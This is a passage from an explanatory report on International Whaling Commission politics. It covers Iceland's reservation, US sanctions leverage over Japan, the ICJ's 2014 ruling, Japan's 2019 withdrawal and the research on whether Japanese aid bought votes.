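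The many formal objections to the reservation had little practical effect. Sweden claimed that the convention now applied to Iceland in full, despite the reservation. The reply in the Dutch Treaty Database cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that objects to a reservation but still accepts the treaty as in force cannot hold the reserving state to the rule it excluded. On that reading, Iceland is not bound by the moratorium whether another government accepts its reservation or merely objects to it. Three governments refused to recognise Iceland as a party at all, but they could not remove it from the IWC or stop its whalers.

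Greenpeace asked what would stop other countries from leaving the International Whaling Commission and rejoining with exemptions, as Iceland had, in a statement carried by Scoop (*Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission threatens whales conservation*). No other country has done so yet. Japan had the most to gain from copying Iceland, but it left in 2019 and has not rejoined.

### How the United States got Japan to withdraw its objection

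Japan also objected, which left it as free as Norway to keep whaling. The IWC could not punish a member for whaling under an objection, but the United States could punish Japan, because Japanese boats caught large amounts of fish in American waters.

Congress had passed two laws for the purpose. The Pelly Amendment of 1971, which its sponsor aimed mainly at Danish salmon fishing, requires the secretary of commerce to "certify" any country whose nationals fish in a way that diminishes the effectiveness of an international conservation programme. The president then decides whether to ban fish imports from that country. In the law's first years, the secretary certified countries five times over whaling. No president imposed a ban, but each time the threat of one led the country to promise to comply, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Japan Whaling Association et al. v. American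 Cetacean Society et al* (1986).

Some members of Congress grew impatient with promises, so the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 made one penalty automatic. Once the secretary certified that a country's actions "diminish the effectiveness" of the whaling convention, the United States had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. These waters extended 200 miles from the coast and included the rich fishing grounds off Alaska. But the law did not define the quoted phrase, and it left the decision to certify with the secretary.

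The Reagan administration used that discretion to bargain. In an exchange of letters on 13 November 1984, Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1 April 1988 and to withdraw its objection to the moratorium. It also agreed to drop a separate objection to a ban on hunting sperm whales in the North Pacific. In return, the secretary of commerce, Malcolm Baldrige, promised not to certify Japan if it kept to agreed limits until whaling ended. Japanese coastal whalers could take up to 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 seasons and 200 in each of the next two.

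Conservation groups had sued shortly before the deal was complete, arguing that the law required Baldrige to certify any country that exceeded an IWC quota. Two lower courts agreed. Japan then said it would withdraw its objection to the moratorium only if the United States got the ruling reversed.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision on 30 June 1986 by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that Congress had given the secretary discretion, and that Baldrige could reasonably prefer a firm promise to stop whaling to sanctions that might not achieve as much. Japan gave notice that year that it was withdrawing its objection.

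Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, quoted a letter Baldrige had written four months before the deal. In it, Baldrige agreed that any commercial whaling after the moratorium took effect would clearly diminish the IWC's effectiveness. Marshall thought Baldrige had replaced the penalty Congress chose with one he liked better. He also doubted that Japan had promised as much as the majority believed, because he read the deal as committing Japan to withdraw a formal objection, not to stop whaling.

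### Research whaling and the end of the fishing threat

Marshall's doubt soon proved justified. Japan's last commercial whaling company dissolved in November 1987, and a new non-profit foundation, the Institute of Cetacean Research, took over the Antarctic hunt under government permits. Japan originally planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. After the IWC recommended against the plan, Japan reduced the catch to 300 minkes and dropped the sperm whales. The ship sailed on 23 December 1987. In February 1988 IWC members voted by post, 19 to 6 with 2 abstentions, to ask Japan to stop.

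Japan's case was stronger than its critics allowed, at least at first. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi 1989), a Japanese law professor's defence of the programme, argued that the 1990 review of the moratorium needed data on whales' ages and death rates, which scientists could get only from dead whales. The Institute sold the meat, but the proceeds had to go back into research. Article VIII exempts research permits from the rest of the convention, so the IWC's recommendations did not bind Japan. But scientists on the IWC's committee disagreed about whether the killing was necessary. In 1987 Britain's fisheries minister, John Gummer, warned IWC members that using science as a cover for commercial hunting would undermine the IWC's credibility.

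The United States certified Japan under both laws on 9 February 1988. In *Letter From Secretary of Commerce Verity to President Reagan*, the new commerce secretary, Verity (1988), recommended the maximum fishing penalty, and Reagan imposed it in April. But Japan no longer had a fishing allocation in American waters to lose. Only two requests remained, for 3,000 tons of sea snails and 5,000 tons of Pacific whiting, and Reagan refused both in a letter to Congress kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) had already called the cut "largely symbolic".

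Japan had lost its allocations for reasons unrelated to whales. American law gave foreign fleets only the fish that American boats could not catch, and the American industry was growing quickly and wanted foreign fleets out. A staff memorandum in the Alaska Senate Resources Committee's *SJR 24 Relating to the Americanization of the fishery* (1985) describes a proposal to end all foreign fishing in the zone by 1988. Japan had therefore given up its objection to keep access that it lost anyway, and the United States could no longer threaten to take that access away.

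The United States could still have banned imports of Japanese fish under the Pelly Amendment, but President Reagan declined to do so in 1988, and no president since has imposed such a ban over whaling. President Clinton imposed no sanctions on Norway after it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The United States certified Iceland under the amendment in 2011 for hunting endangered fin whales (Kline 2011, *Whales Win Another Round*, Greenpeace), and again in 2014 for trading in whale meat. By then Iceland had exported more than $17 million worth of whale products over two years, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. HSI, another animal-welfare group, notes that no certification of a whaling nation has ever led to trade sanctions.

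An import ban was a harder threat to carry out than a cut in foreign fishing, because it would have raised prices for American buyers and invited a trade dispute. A fishing cut left more fish for American boats. The 1984 bargain worked because the penalty was automatic once the secretary certified Japan and would have done the United States little harm.

### The compromise that failed in 2010

By 2010 all three countries were setting their own catch limits, outside the IWC's control. That April the IWC's chairman, Cristian Maquieira of Chile, proposed a ten-year compromise. Norway, Iceland and Japan would stop using their exemptions, and the IWC would set lower limits for them. International observers would sail with the whalers, and DNA records would help inspectors trace the meat. No other country could start whaling. The moratorium would formally remain, but its supporters would have to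 accept some commercial whaling.

The deal would have limited Japan to 400 Antarctic minkes a year for five years and then 200. Even the higher limit was less than half of Japan's own target of 850, but Japan rarely reached that target. It had caught about 450 in several recent seasons, so for the first five years the deal would have spared few whales there.

The members discussed the plan in private in Agadir, Morocco, that June and gave up without a vote. Australia and many Latin American governments insisted on an end date for any hunting in the Southern Ocean, which the IWC had declared a whale sanctuary in 1994. Japan was willing to reduce its Antarctic catch but not to phase it out. Iceland sold much of its whale meat to Japan, so it objected to a clause that would have barred international trade in the meat. The United States and New Zealand had supported the talks but could not get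 the members to agree.

Neither side lost much in the short run by failing to agree. The whaling states could keep hunting under their exemptions, and their opponents could keep the zero catch limit, which they regarded as a matter of principle. Australia also had another way to challenge Japan's programme, through a case it had filed on 31 May, three weeks before the meeting.

### Australia v. Japan

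Australia asked the International Court of Justice to rule that the second phase of Japan's Antarctic programme, JARPA II, was not research. Japan replied that the court had no jurisdiction and that a government could decide for itself which permits to issue. The judges unanimously ruled that they had jurisdiction.

The International Court of Justice held that a state's own view of its whaling permits could not settle whether the killing was "for purposes of scientific research". Under the court's two-part test, a programme had to involve scientific research, and its use of lethal methods had to be reasonable, in design and in practice, for achieving its stated aims. The court rejected Australia's four-part definition of scientific research without offering its own, and it did not examine officials' private motives. Japan could sell the meat, but it could not fund the research by killing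 more whales than the research needed.

JARPA II passed the first part but failed the second. The judges accepted that some of the data could come only from dead whales, but they found no good reason for killing so many. The minke target was about double the earlier programme's, though the two had much the same aims. Japan had also launched JARPA II in 2005 before the IWC's scientists had finished reviewing the earlier programme.

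The actual catches hurt Japan's case further.

| Species | Yearly target | What Japan killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10 percent | 853 in 2005/06, about 450 in several later seasons, 103 in 2012/13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan never revised its targets or aims to fit these catches, and said it could get useful results from far fewer whales. This suggested to the court that the targets were larger than the science required. One of the programme's stated aims was to model how whale species compete for food, which was hard to reconcile with catching almost no fin or humpback whales, two of its three target species. By Japan's own calculations, even the targets for those two species were too small to give the information it wanted. The court also found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could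 replace some of the killing. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's objectives.

The same twelve-to-four majority that rejected the permits also found that Japan had breached the moratorium in every year since 2005. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for JARPA II. Australia had wanted a further order against any future whaling that was not genuine research. The judges thought this unnecessary because the convention already forbade such whaling, and said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when it considered new permits.

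Japan said at once that it would comply, as UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported. It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following summer. In late 2015 it returned with a new programme that targeted 333 minkes a year and no fin or humpback whales. The judgment therefore stopped the Antarctic hunt for only one season and cut its target by more than half. Shortly before returning, Japan had changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes over marine life. This made a second case much harder to bring, so it is unknown whether the new programme would have passed the court's test.

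### Did the opt-outs save the convention or empty the rule?

Babcock (2013), in *Why Changing Norms is a More Just Solution*, treats the whaling regime as a failure and blames the right to opt out, the research exemption and the lack of enforcement. Babcock thinks killing whales is wrong even as part of a plan to save more of them, and would rely on campaigners to change attitudes in the whaling countries. Hovden, in *International Whaling* (2023), would instead let members hunt abundant stocks under strict IWC rules, which would give whaling nations a reason to stay and let the IWC supervise them. Hovden adds that foreign hostility pushes countries like Japan to keep a declining industry going.

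Objecting to the moratorium did not become common among members. Most had no whaling industry and so no use for an exemption. Of the seven governments that voted against the moratorium, only Norway and the Soviet Union still had objections in force by the end of 1988, which is fewer than critics might have expected.

Very little of the rule still applied, though, to the states that did use an exemption. A government that opts out of a zero limit sets its own limit, because no other IWC limit takes its place. The convention offered whaling states a choice between no commercial hunting and hunting on their own terms, and the 2010 plan was an attempt to create a middle option. Herzog and Parson note that the three countries' catches have stayed far below pre-moratorium levels, but the exemptions did not require this.

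The exemptions also differed in how well they kept states in the IWC. Norway has remained a member throughout, and Iceland rejoined once it could do so with an exemption. Both can openly call their hunts commercial. Japan had to defend each permit as science, which exposed it to yearly disputes with the IWC's scientists and then to defeat in court. It left five years after that defeat. Three countries are too few to prove that an open exemption lasts better than a disguised one, and Japan had other reasons to leave. Still, American pressure had pushed Japan to give up an open exemption for a disguised one, which led to a longer and more bitter dispute.

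An exemption can also be temporary. Herzog and Parson compare whaling with the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, which governments suspended voluntarily in 1983. Russia kept dumping and objected when the other parties adopted a binding ban in 1993. It changed course after Japan promised to help pay for a waste-processing plant in eastern Russia, and withdrew its objection in 2005. Russia had wanted a cheap way to get rid of waste, so another government could offer it a substitute. A similar offer was much harder to design for Norway, Iceland and Japan because they were defending the hunt itself.

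## Why did Japan leave the whaling commission in 2019, and what followed?

Japan left because it had no realistic chance of winning enough votes to lift the moratorium, and because leaders with ties to whaling districts cared about whaling far more than the size of the hunt would suggest. Since July 2019, it has hunted whales commercially in its own waters, under limits it sets itself, and has stopped whaling in the Antarctic. The commission lost its second-largest contributor, but Japan's allies remained members.

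### The votes at Florianópolis

Joji Morishita, a Japanese official, chaired the IWC's September 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. Japan proposed a package there called the "Way Forward", which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018) describes. A new Sustainable Whaling Committee would propose catch limits for stocks that the IWC's scientists had already found healthy, and the members would add those limits to the Schedule. Japan also wanted to amend the convention so that later changes to the Schedule would need a simple majority instead of three-quarters.

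Norway, Iceland and some African and Caribbean governments supported the package. Australia, the European Union, the United States and a bloc of Latin American countries opposed it. The Australian delegate complained that Japan wanted everyone to agree to a plan it had circulated only three months earlier. The American delegate pointed out that the plan did not address whether whalers would be adequately supervised. Japan's supporters called the IWC dysfunctional because it had no catch limits for commercial whaling. New Zealand's delegate replied that it did have limits, which were set at zero. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise on the voting rule.

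On 14 September the members rejected the package by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions. Japan needed three-quarters of the 68 votes cast for or against, or 51, so it was 24 short. It would also have lost under the simple majority rule it was proposing. Nineteen members did not take part in the vote, some because they had not paid their dues. If all nineteen had backed Japan, it would have had 46 votes out of 87, a majority but well short of three-quarters.

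The day before, Brazil had won a vote on a rival text, the Florianópolis Declaration, by 40 to 27 with 4 abstentions. It describes commercial whaling as an economic activity that is no longer necessary, reaffirms the moratorium and rejects lethal research as unnecessary. As a resolution, it needed only a simple majority and is not binding. But the vote showed Japan that most of the voting members no longer saw the moratorium as temporary. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate predicted that the IWC would not survive.

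Japan's complaint that the IWC could not make decisions about whaling was only partly fair. The members could not agree on commercial whaling, but at the same meeting they voted 58 to 7 to approve new catch limits for indigenous subsistence hunters in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean. Japan voted with Australia and the European Union on those limits.

After the defeat, Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, said that Japan would fundamentally reassess its position in the IWC. The government announced on 26 December that Japan would withdraw. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Japan's decision to quit the International Whaling Commission is officially confirmed* (2019), the formal notice was dated the same day and took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan kept its vote until then. The Japan Times (2018) called the withdrawal an extremely rare case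 of postwar Japan leaving a major international organization.

### Why Japan left

The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), printed in the IWC's scientific journal, blames the other members for the withdrawal. It describes the 2018 package as a substantial compromise and concludes that countries with different views on whaling could not coexist in the IWC. The vote count supports the claim that Japan could not win. But Japan had stayed in the IWC after it turned down much smaller requests, in 2005, 2006, 2012 and 2014, to let Japanese coastal communities hunt minke whales. The 2018 defeat therefore does not by itself explain why Japan left in 2019.

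Michal Kolmaš, a scholar of Japanese foreign policy, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails* that Japan's decision to leave the commission can only be understood as political. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted Japan to act as a strong and sovereign country, and treated whaling as part of its culture. Toshihiro Nikai, a senior figure in the ruling party, was a prominent supporter of whaling. Abe's district included Shimonoseki, the home port of the Antarctic whaling fleet, and Nikai's included the whaling town of Taiji. Whaling employed only about 1,000 people nationally, but they were concentrated in places that were politically important to the country's leaders.

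Kolmaš also thinks that foreign pressure made leaving more popular. Between 2002 and 2017 the activist group Sea Shepherd ran eleven campaigns against Japan's whaling fleet, using water jets and butyric acid, and Japanese politicians could present this as an attack on the country. In a 2019 poll, 53 percent of Japanese people approved of the withdrawal and 37 percent did not, although most of them rarely or never eat whale. The poll shows that leaving was safe for the government, but not that the protests were the reason, since people may have supported whaling because their government did.

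According to Kolmaš, Japan's diplomatic and economic appeal, including its aid to countries that voted with it, had also weakened so much that it could no longer hope to build a winning coalition.

Two other explanations concern the Antarctic hunt. The Iruka & Kujira (Dolphin & Whale) Action Network (2018), a Japanese campaign group, said the government blamed the IWC to hide its own reasons for ending research whaling, including the cost. The research hunts needed about $10 million a year in subsidies, by Kolmaš's figures, and the factory ship dated from 1987. The International Court of Justice had also ruled against an earlier Antarctic programme in 2014, so Japan could expect close scrutiny of any new one. But Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 and hunted there for four more seasons, and Kolmaš notes that it had made legal preparations to continue.

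Japan could have stopped issuing permits and stayed in the IWC, so neither the cost nor the court ruling required it to leave. The cost and the ruling better explain why Japan was willing to give up the Antarctic hunt. Leaving was the way to keep some whaling going at home without calling it research, which is what politicians from whaling districts wanted.

*What Drives Japanese Whaling Policy?* (2016) offered a different political explanation, arguing that Japan defended whaling partly to influence the rules in fisheries agreements that mattered more to its economy. The exit does not fit that explanation well. Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries expert, warned in The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019) that leaving would weaken Japan's position in negotiations over those agreements. Japan was asking China, South Korea,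 Taiwan and the European Union to accept tighter limits on saury, mackerel and sardines in the Pacific, and would now have to do so after leaving an agreement itself.

### What Japan gained and gave up

Japan had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium, so as a member of the commission it could not hunt whales commercially anywhere, though it could issue research permits for any ocean. Leaving the commission freed it from the moratorium but also ended its access to the research exemption.

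| | Until June 2019 | Since July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Research permits under Article VIII | Japan's own licences |
| Waters | Antarctic and north-west Pacific | Japan's territorial sea and its 200-mile exclusive economic zone |
| Species | Minke and sei | Minke, Bryde's and sei, with fin whales added in 2024 |
| Limits | 333 whales a year in the Antarctic and 304 in the Pacific | 227 whales for the rest of 2019 |

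Japan also promised to calculate its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, a cautious formula that the IWC endorsed in 1994 but has never used.

Tokyo Review's *The Whaling Controversy* (2019) suggests that Japan ended the Antarctic hunt to soften the backlash against its withdrawal. If so, this only partly worked. The Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* (2018) called the withdrawal extremely disappointing, even though Japan was also ending the Antarctic programme that Australia had gone to court to stop. Opponents of whaling gained an end to hunting in a whale sanctuary but lost any vote over Japan's hunting elsewhere.

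Komatsu argued that Japan should have left the IWC but stayed in the whaling convention, which would have preserved its right to research whaling while it resumed commercial hunting at home. Japan probably could not have done this, because the convention makes every party a member of the IWC, and a party with no objection in force is bound by the zero catch limits whether or not it attends the meetings.

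Iceland's route was more realistic, and Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018) suggested that Japan might rejoin the IWC the same way. But Iceland was readmitted by a single vote, and more governments would have been determined to keep Japan out.

### Catches, fin whales and the market

Japan's catch has fallen since it left the commission. Its whalers killed 294 whales in 2023, less than half the number its two research programmes had allowed each year. Most of the fall comes from the end of the Antarctic hunt.

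In 2024 Japan added fin whales to its commercial hunt, with a catch limit of 59, and killed 30 that year. In its withdrawal statement, Japan had promised to hunt only species that the IWC's Scientific Committee had assessed as abundant, and had named minke, Bryde's and sei whales but not fin whales. At the IWC's 2024 meeting, Britain's delegate said that the committee had last assessed North Pacific fin whales in 1975, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The committee's chairman replied that a new assessment was not a priority and that adding one would mean dropping another. Two days earlier, in a separate debate on commercial whaling, Japan had said that the scientific basis for its whaling was public.

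Outsiders also dispute how Japan calculates its limits. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) says that Japan, Norway and Iceland all claim to use methods in line with the IWC's, but that none of their limits has gone through the IWC's own procedure, which is more cautious. It adds that the Scientific Committee disagrees with Japan's statements about this. The European Union opposes whaling, so its view is not neutral, but the disagreement illustrates how Japan's obligations changed when it left. As a member, Japan had to submit its research plans to the committee for review before it issued permits, whereas it now chooses what to submit.

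Demand for whale meat was already low when Japan left. National Geographic's *Japan will resume commercial whaling. Get the facts* cites an estimate of 4,000 to 5,000 tons a year, or about an ounce per person. Domestic production in 2019 was about 1,000 tons, according to Kolmaš, and imports made up part of the difference. According to a July 2026 commentary in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, sales of whale meat from Japan's coastal hunt were still only a little over 1,000 tons in 2023, and the Japanese government still subsidises the industry. The commentary is openly hostile to Japan, and its figure of 100,000 whaling jobs is a hundred times Kolmaš's, so its numbers may be unreliable.

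The industry has invested despite this. The whaling company Kyodo Senpaku put a new factory ship, the Kangei Maru, into service in 2024. The ship is 113 metres long, and its crew can butcher whales, pack the meat and freeze up to 450 tons of it on board, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026). It first called at the port of Hakata in August 2026, and the company said the visit was meant to get more people in Fukuoka to eat whale. A company with a new ship and too few customers has reason to seek larger catches or new species, but also to ask the government for help.

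### Does the law of the sea still tie Japan to the IWC?

Japan still has duties concerning whales after leaving the whaling convention, because it is a party to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. For whales and dolphins, Article 65 of that treaty requires states to "work through the appropriate international organizations for their conservation, management and study".

Most IWC members read this as a duty to cooperate with the IWC. In a 2024 resolution affirming the moratorium, they reminded non-members of that duty and urged all governments to submit their catch limit calculations to the Scientific Committee at least every six years, and always before hunting a new species. The European Union had proposed the resolution in response to what EIA quotes as a "recent and significant expansion" of Japan's whaling. Peru and Colombia abstained because they are not parties to the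 law of the sea convention.

Article 65 can be read in other ways, because it refers to "organizations" in the plural and does not name the IWC. Denmark voted for the resolution but said that the IWC was not the only suitable body, and pointed to the North Atlantic commission that Norway and Iceland helped to found in 1992. Japan can't make much use of that argument, because it does not belong to the North Atlantic body and hunts in a different ocean. It relies instead on its work as an observer with the IWC's Scientific Committee.

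It is unclear whether an observer that shares data but accepts no limits is "working through" the IWC, and no court has ruled on it. Komatsu thought anti-whaling governments might sue. But the law of the sea convention lets a coastal state refuse compulsory judgment in some disputes over living resources in its own zone, so Japan's retreat to its own waters made its hunt harder to challenge in court, as well as less offensive to critics.

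In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that the EU support practical penalties instead. IWC members would refuse port services to ships that hunt whales commercially without the IWC's endorsement, and would ban their own companies from financing such whaling. These measures would not need Japan's consent, but they would have little effect on ships that hunt near Japan and land their catch there.

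### What the exit did to the IWC

Japan had been the IWC's second-largest contributor, after the United States, according to European Scientist's *Japan's perplexing decision to resume commercial whaling*. Its departure must have hurt the IWC's finances, but the commission was short of money before Japan left. At the 2018 meeting, sixteen members had lost their voting rights over unpaid dues, and the EU was worried about the shortage's effect on scientific work.

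By 2024 the IWC had cut its research budget by 30 percent and its Scientific Committee's meeting budget by 62 percent, and was trying to sell its old headquarters. Officials blamed a shortfall of almost £2 million on members' fees that had not kept up with inflation over the previous decade. It is unclear how much of the shortfall came from losing Japan's dues. The cuts have made it harder for the committee to check Japan's whaling, as the reply about fin whales showed.

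Japan's exit did not set off the wave of departures that some delegates had predicted. The IWC had 89 members when it rejected Japan's proposal in 2018, 88 in 2024 and 89 again in 2026. Japan's allies had little to gain from leaving, since most of them have no whaling industry and are useful to the whaling side mainly for their votes.

Japan's absence has weakened its allies in the commission. A minority can block changes to the Schedule, and for twenty years Japan and its allies had blocked a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In 2018 the sanctuary proposal failed by a wide margin, with 39 votes for and 25 against. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14, and one fewer vote against would have let it pass. Japan's vote would have made the proposal's defeat more secure, but its exit explains only one of the eleven votes the opponents lost. Several delegates from developing countries could not get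 visas for the meeting in Peru, and other members were absent or had no voting rights.

Japan still takes part in the IWC without a vote. It promised to keep supplying a ship and crew for the commission's North Pacific whale surveys, which give the Scientific Committee data it could not easily afford to collect. In the 2024 debate on whaling outside the IWC, Japan defended itself and pointed to the duties that the resolution's wording would place on non-members.

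Other governments have continued to argue for commercial whaling. At the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path to lifting the moratorium. Palau, Togo, St. Kitts and Nevis and St. Lucia co-sponsored it. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that supporters abandoned the resolution on the last day without a vote. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again, so neither side could change the rules even after Japan left.

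## Did aid buy votes in the whaling commission?

Japan probably used aid to reward poor countries for voting with it. The strongest statistical study found that Japan's aid to these countries rose after they joined its side in the International Whaling Commission (IWC), not before. Claims of threats and paid travel come from individual officials and newspapers, and Japan denied buying votes. Even with its new allies, Japan never came close to the three-quarters majority it needed to lift the moratorium.

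### How much one vote can matter

Any state may join the IWC if it accepts the whaling convention and pays its dues, even if it has no whalers or coast. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, notes that landlocked Switzerland and Luxembourg are on the anti-whaling side and landlocked Mongolia is on Japan's. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, so a small island's vote counts as much as that of the United States and may cost far less to influence.

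If all 88 members of a commission voted, a resolution, which needs a simple majority, would take 45 votes, and a change to the Schedule, which needs three-quarters, would take 66. Twenty-three opponents, about a quarter of the members, could therefore block a change that the other 65 wanted. Abstentions do not count, so a change passes only if

y ≥ 3n

where *y* is the number of votes for it and *n* the number against. Each opponent cancels out three supporters. A government that recruits a new member to vote against a change forces the other side to find three more votes. If it persuades a supporter to switch sides, the other side has to find four.

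Votes are therefore much more useful for blocking a change than for making one. The rule made it harder for Japan to lift the moratorium but easier to block new whale sanctuaries. In October 2026 the proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary fell four votes short of the 43 it needed, according to the Greenpeace Switzerland press release *Internationale Walfangkonferenz* (Gysin, 2026). Those figures imply 39 votes for and 18 against. The proposal would have passed if four opponents had switched sides, but if none did, it needed 15 more supporters. The release quotes Franziska Saalmann, a marine biologist at Greenpeace Germany, who noted that Finland and Luxembourg, which usually support whale protection, were absent. Their two votes would not have changed the result.

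### Recruitment by both sides

Opponents of whaling were the first to benefit from open membership. The IWC grew quickly between 1976 and 1982, and most of the new members were wealthy countries that did no commercial whaling, according to Dippel. Their votes and a change of attitude among older members produced the majority for the moratorium.

Some of the newcomers were small developing states, including Seychelles, Antigua and Barbuda, and St Lucia. In 1991 Forbes magazine reported that environmental campaigners had recruited several such states before the 1982 vote, prepared their paperwork and paid their dues. Greenpeace disputed the article, and the claim remains an allegation. If the claim is true, the recruitment could have decided the vote. The moratorium needed a three-quarters majority and passed by 25 votes to 7, so it would have failed if five of its supporters had never joined.

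Japan's side grew later, as the IWC expanded from 40 members in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Many of the new members were poor countries with no history in the commission, such as Mali and Mongolia. By 2005, 25 of the members that received foreign aid, or about 65 percent of them, were voting with Japan.

A few older members changed sides. Antigua and Barbuda voted with Japan on 15 percent of proposals in 1995, missed the next year's meeting, and voted with Japan on every proposal from 1997 to 1999. If anti-whaling campaigners did help bring it into the commission, they had lost its support by 1997.

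Opponents of whaling kept recruiting too. Seven more countries that receive no aid joined their side after 2000, many of them recent members of the European Union. Britain informally led this side, and The Independent reported in 2007 that British diplomats had persuaded many countries to join, though not in exchange for aid. Both sides brought in governments with no direct interest in whaling, but Japan is accused of paying for its recruits.

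### The allegations and Japan's denials

In July 2000 Atherton Martin, Dominica's environment minister, resigned after the country voted with Japan against a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. Martin said that the cabinet had agreed to abstain, and that Japan had threatened to reconsider its aid projects in Dominica. This account is more credible than a rumour because it came from a minister who resigned over the matter. But Dominica had already voted with Japan on every proposal since 1997, so if Japan did make a threat, it was probably trying to keep Dominica's support rather than gain it.

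A year later Masayuki Komatsu, then a senior official at Japan's Fisheries Agency, told Australia's national broadcaster that Japan had no military power to use abroad and relied on diplomacy and development aid to win support for its position. Newspapers reported the interview as an admission of vote-buying. The remark shows that one official saw aid as a way to gain influence, but Komatsu did not describe a payment for any particular vote. New Zealand's prime minister said that Japan had been "caught red-handed". Dippel, who found the comment in The Economist, notes that the magazine gave no further details.

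Japanese officials denied that aid depended on votes. They said Japan gave aid to many countries, including opponents of whaling. That is true, and India and Brazil are examples, but Japan could still have given extra aid to governments that joined its side.

The Sunday Times made the most detailed accusations in June 2010, shortly before the IWC met in Agadir to discuss the compromise on whaling. Its reporters posed as representatives of a wealthy opponent of whaling and offered aid to officials from several countries that voted with Japan. According to the newspaper, some officials were willing to discuss changing their votes, and some said Japan paid for their travel and hotels or that their governments supported Japan because of its aid. Japan again denied buying votes.

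The investigation is better evidence that some votes were for sale than that Japan had bought them, because the officials thought they were negotiating with a rival bidder and had reason to exaggerate what Japan was already giving them.

Another argument concerns secret ballots, which Japan proposed at every annual meeting from 2001 to 2006. In 2005 the members rejected the idea by 30 votes to 27, according to The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat*. Three new members that seemed to favour Japan did not vote, because they had not paid their dues or had not yet arrived, but their votes would only have produced a tie.

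African and Caribbean governments said that secrecy would protect them from pressure by conservation groups and anti-whaling states. Secrecy would also have made it harder for a buyer to check that a government had voted as promised, which seems to count against the accusation of vote buying. But Dippel suggests that governments might have accepted smaller rewards if their own voters could not see how they voted. A poll commissioned by the campaign group WWF suggested that few people in most of the pro-whaling countries supported whaling. Japan's proposal is therefore consistent with both vote buying and a wish to protect governments from pressure.

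### When is a vote bought?

A government can receive aid from Japan and vote with Japan without having made a deal. Island states that depend on fishing may believe that countries should be free to hunt any marine animal that is plentiful enough. Japan may also prefer to pay for fishing harbours in countries that share this view. Then aid and votes would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

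Aid bought a vote only if the aid depended on the vote and the government would otherwise have voted differently or stayed away. Nobody can observe how a government would have voted without the aid, but researchers can check whether the aid and the vote changed around the same time, which changed first, and whether other donors also changed their aid then.

Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, compared Japanese aid with the IWC votes of 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004, taking account of the countries' development needs and economic ties with Japan. Aid was significantly associated with voting records under a range of statistical methods. Miller and Dolsak concluded that Japan had used material incentives to defend its cultural preference for whaling.

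Dippel finds this evidence unconvincing. Miller and Dolsak looked only at Japanese aid, but if a country's aid from every donor rose in the same year, whaling would be an unlikely reason for the increase. They also studied only countries that were already members, although aid could have persuaded a country to join.

Dippel repeated their analysis and that of a 2009 paper by Jonathan Strand and John Tuman on Japanese aid to very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Neither result held when Dippel compared each country with itself over time, or when the calculation accounted for observations of the same country not being independent. A country that always received a lot of Japanese aid and always voted with Japan would have added to the original association, but it provides no evidence about whether changes in aid led to changes in voting.

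### What happened to aid when countries changed sides

Dippel's own study covers aid from 1982 to 2006 and votes from 1991 to 2006. It counts a country as voting with Japan in a given year if it did so on more than 75 percent of proposals. It then compares aid from Japan with aid from the three largest donors on the other side: the United States, Britain and France. In simplified form, the model is

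aid = pair + year + α₁(Japan × V) + α₂(opponents × V) + controls

*Aid* is the yearly aid per head from one donor to one recipient, and *V* is 1 in years when the recipient votes with Japan and 0 otherwise. The *pair* term removes lasting differences between donor-recipient pairs, such as colonial history. The *year* term, which is separate for each donor, removes changes in aid shared by all of that donor's recipients. α₁ should be positive if Japan rewards votes, and α₂ should be negative if its opponents punish them.

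Both predictions held. With the full set of controls, a country received about $11 more aid per head from Japan in years when it voted with Japan, and about $8 less from each of the three opposing donors. The increase from Japan is large compared with the average of about $7 per head that Japan gave across all 148 recipients in the data. Countries seemed to gain no extra aid from the act of leaving or joining the anti-whaling side itself, though few changed position in a way that would test this.

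The timing is better evidence of cause than these averages are. The table gives Dippel's estimates of how much yearly aid per person differed from its earlier level.

| Year, counted from when a country joined Japan's side | Aid from Japan | Aid from each opposing donor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | No change | $9 lower |
| 1 year before | No change | $12 lower |
| 1 year after | $9 higher | $14 lower |
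| 2 years after | $18 higher | $18 lower |
| 3 or more years after | $18 higher | $19 lower |

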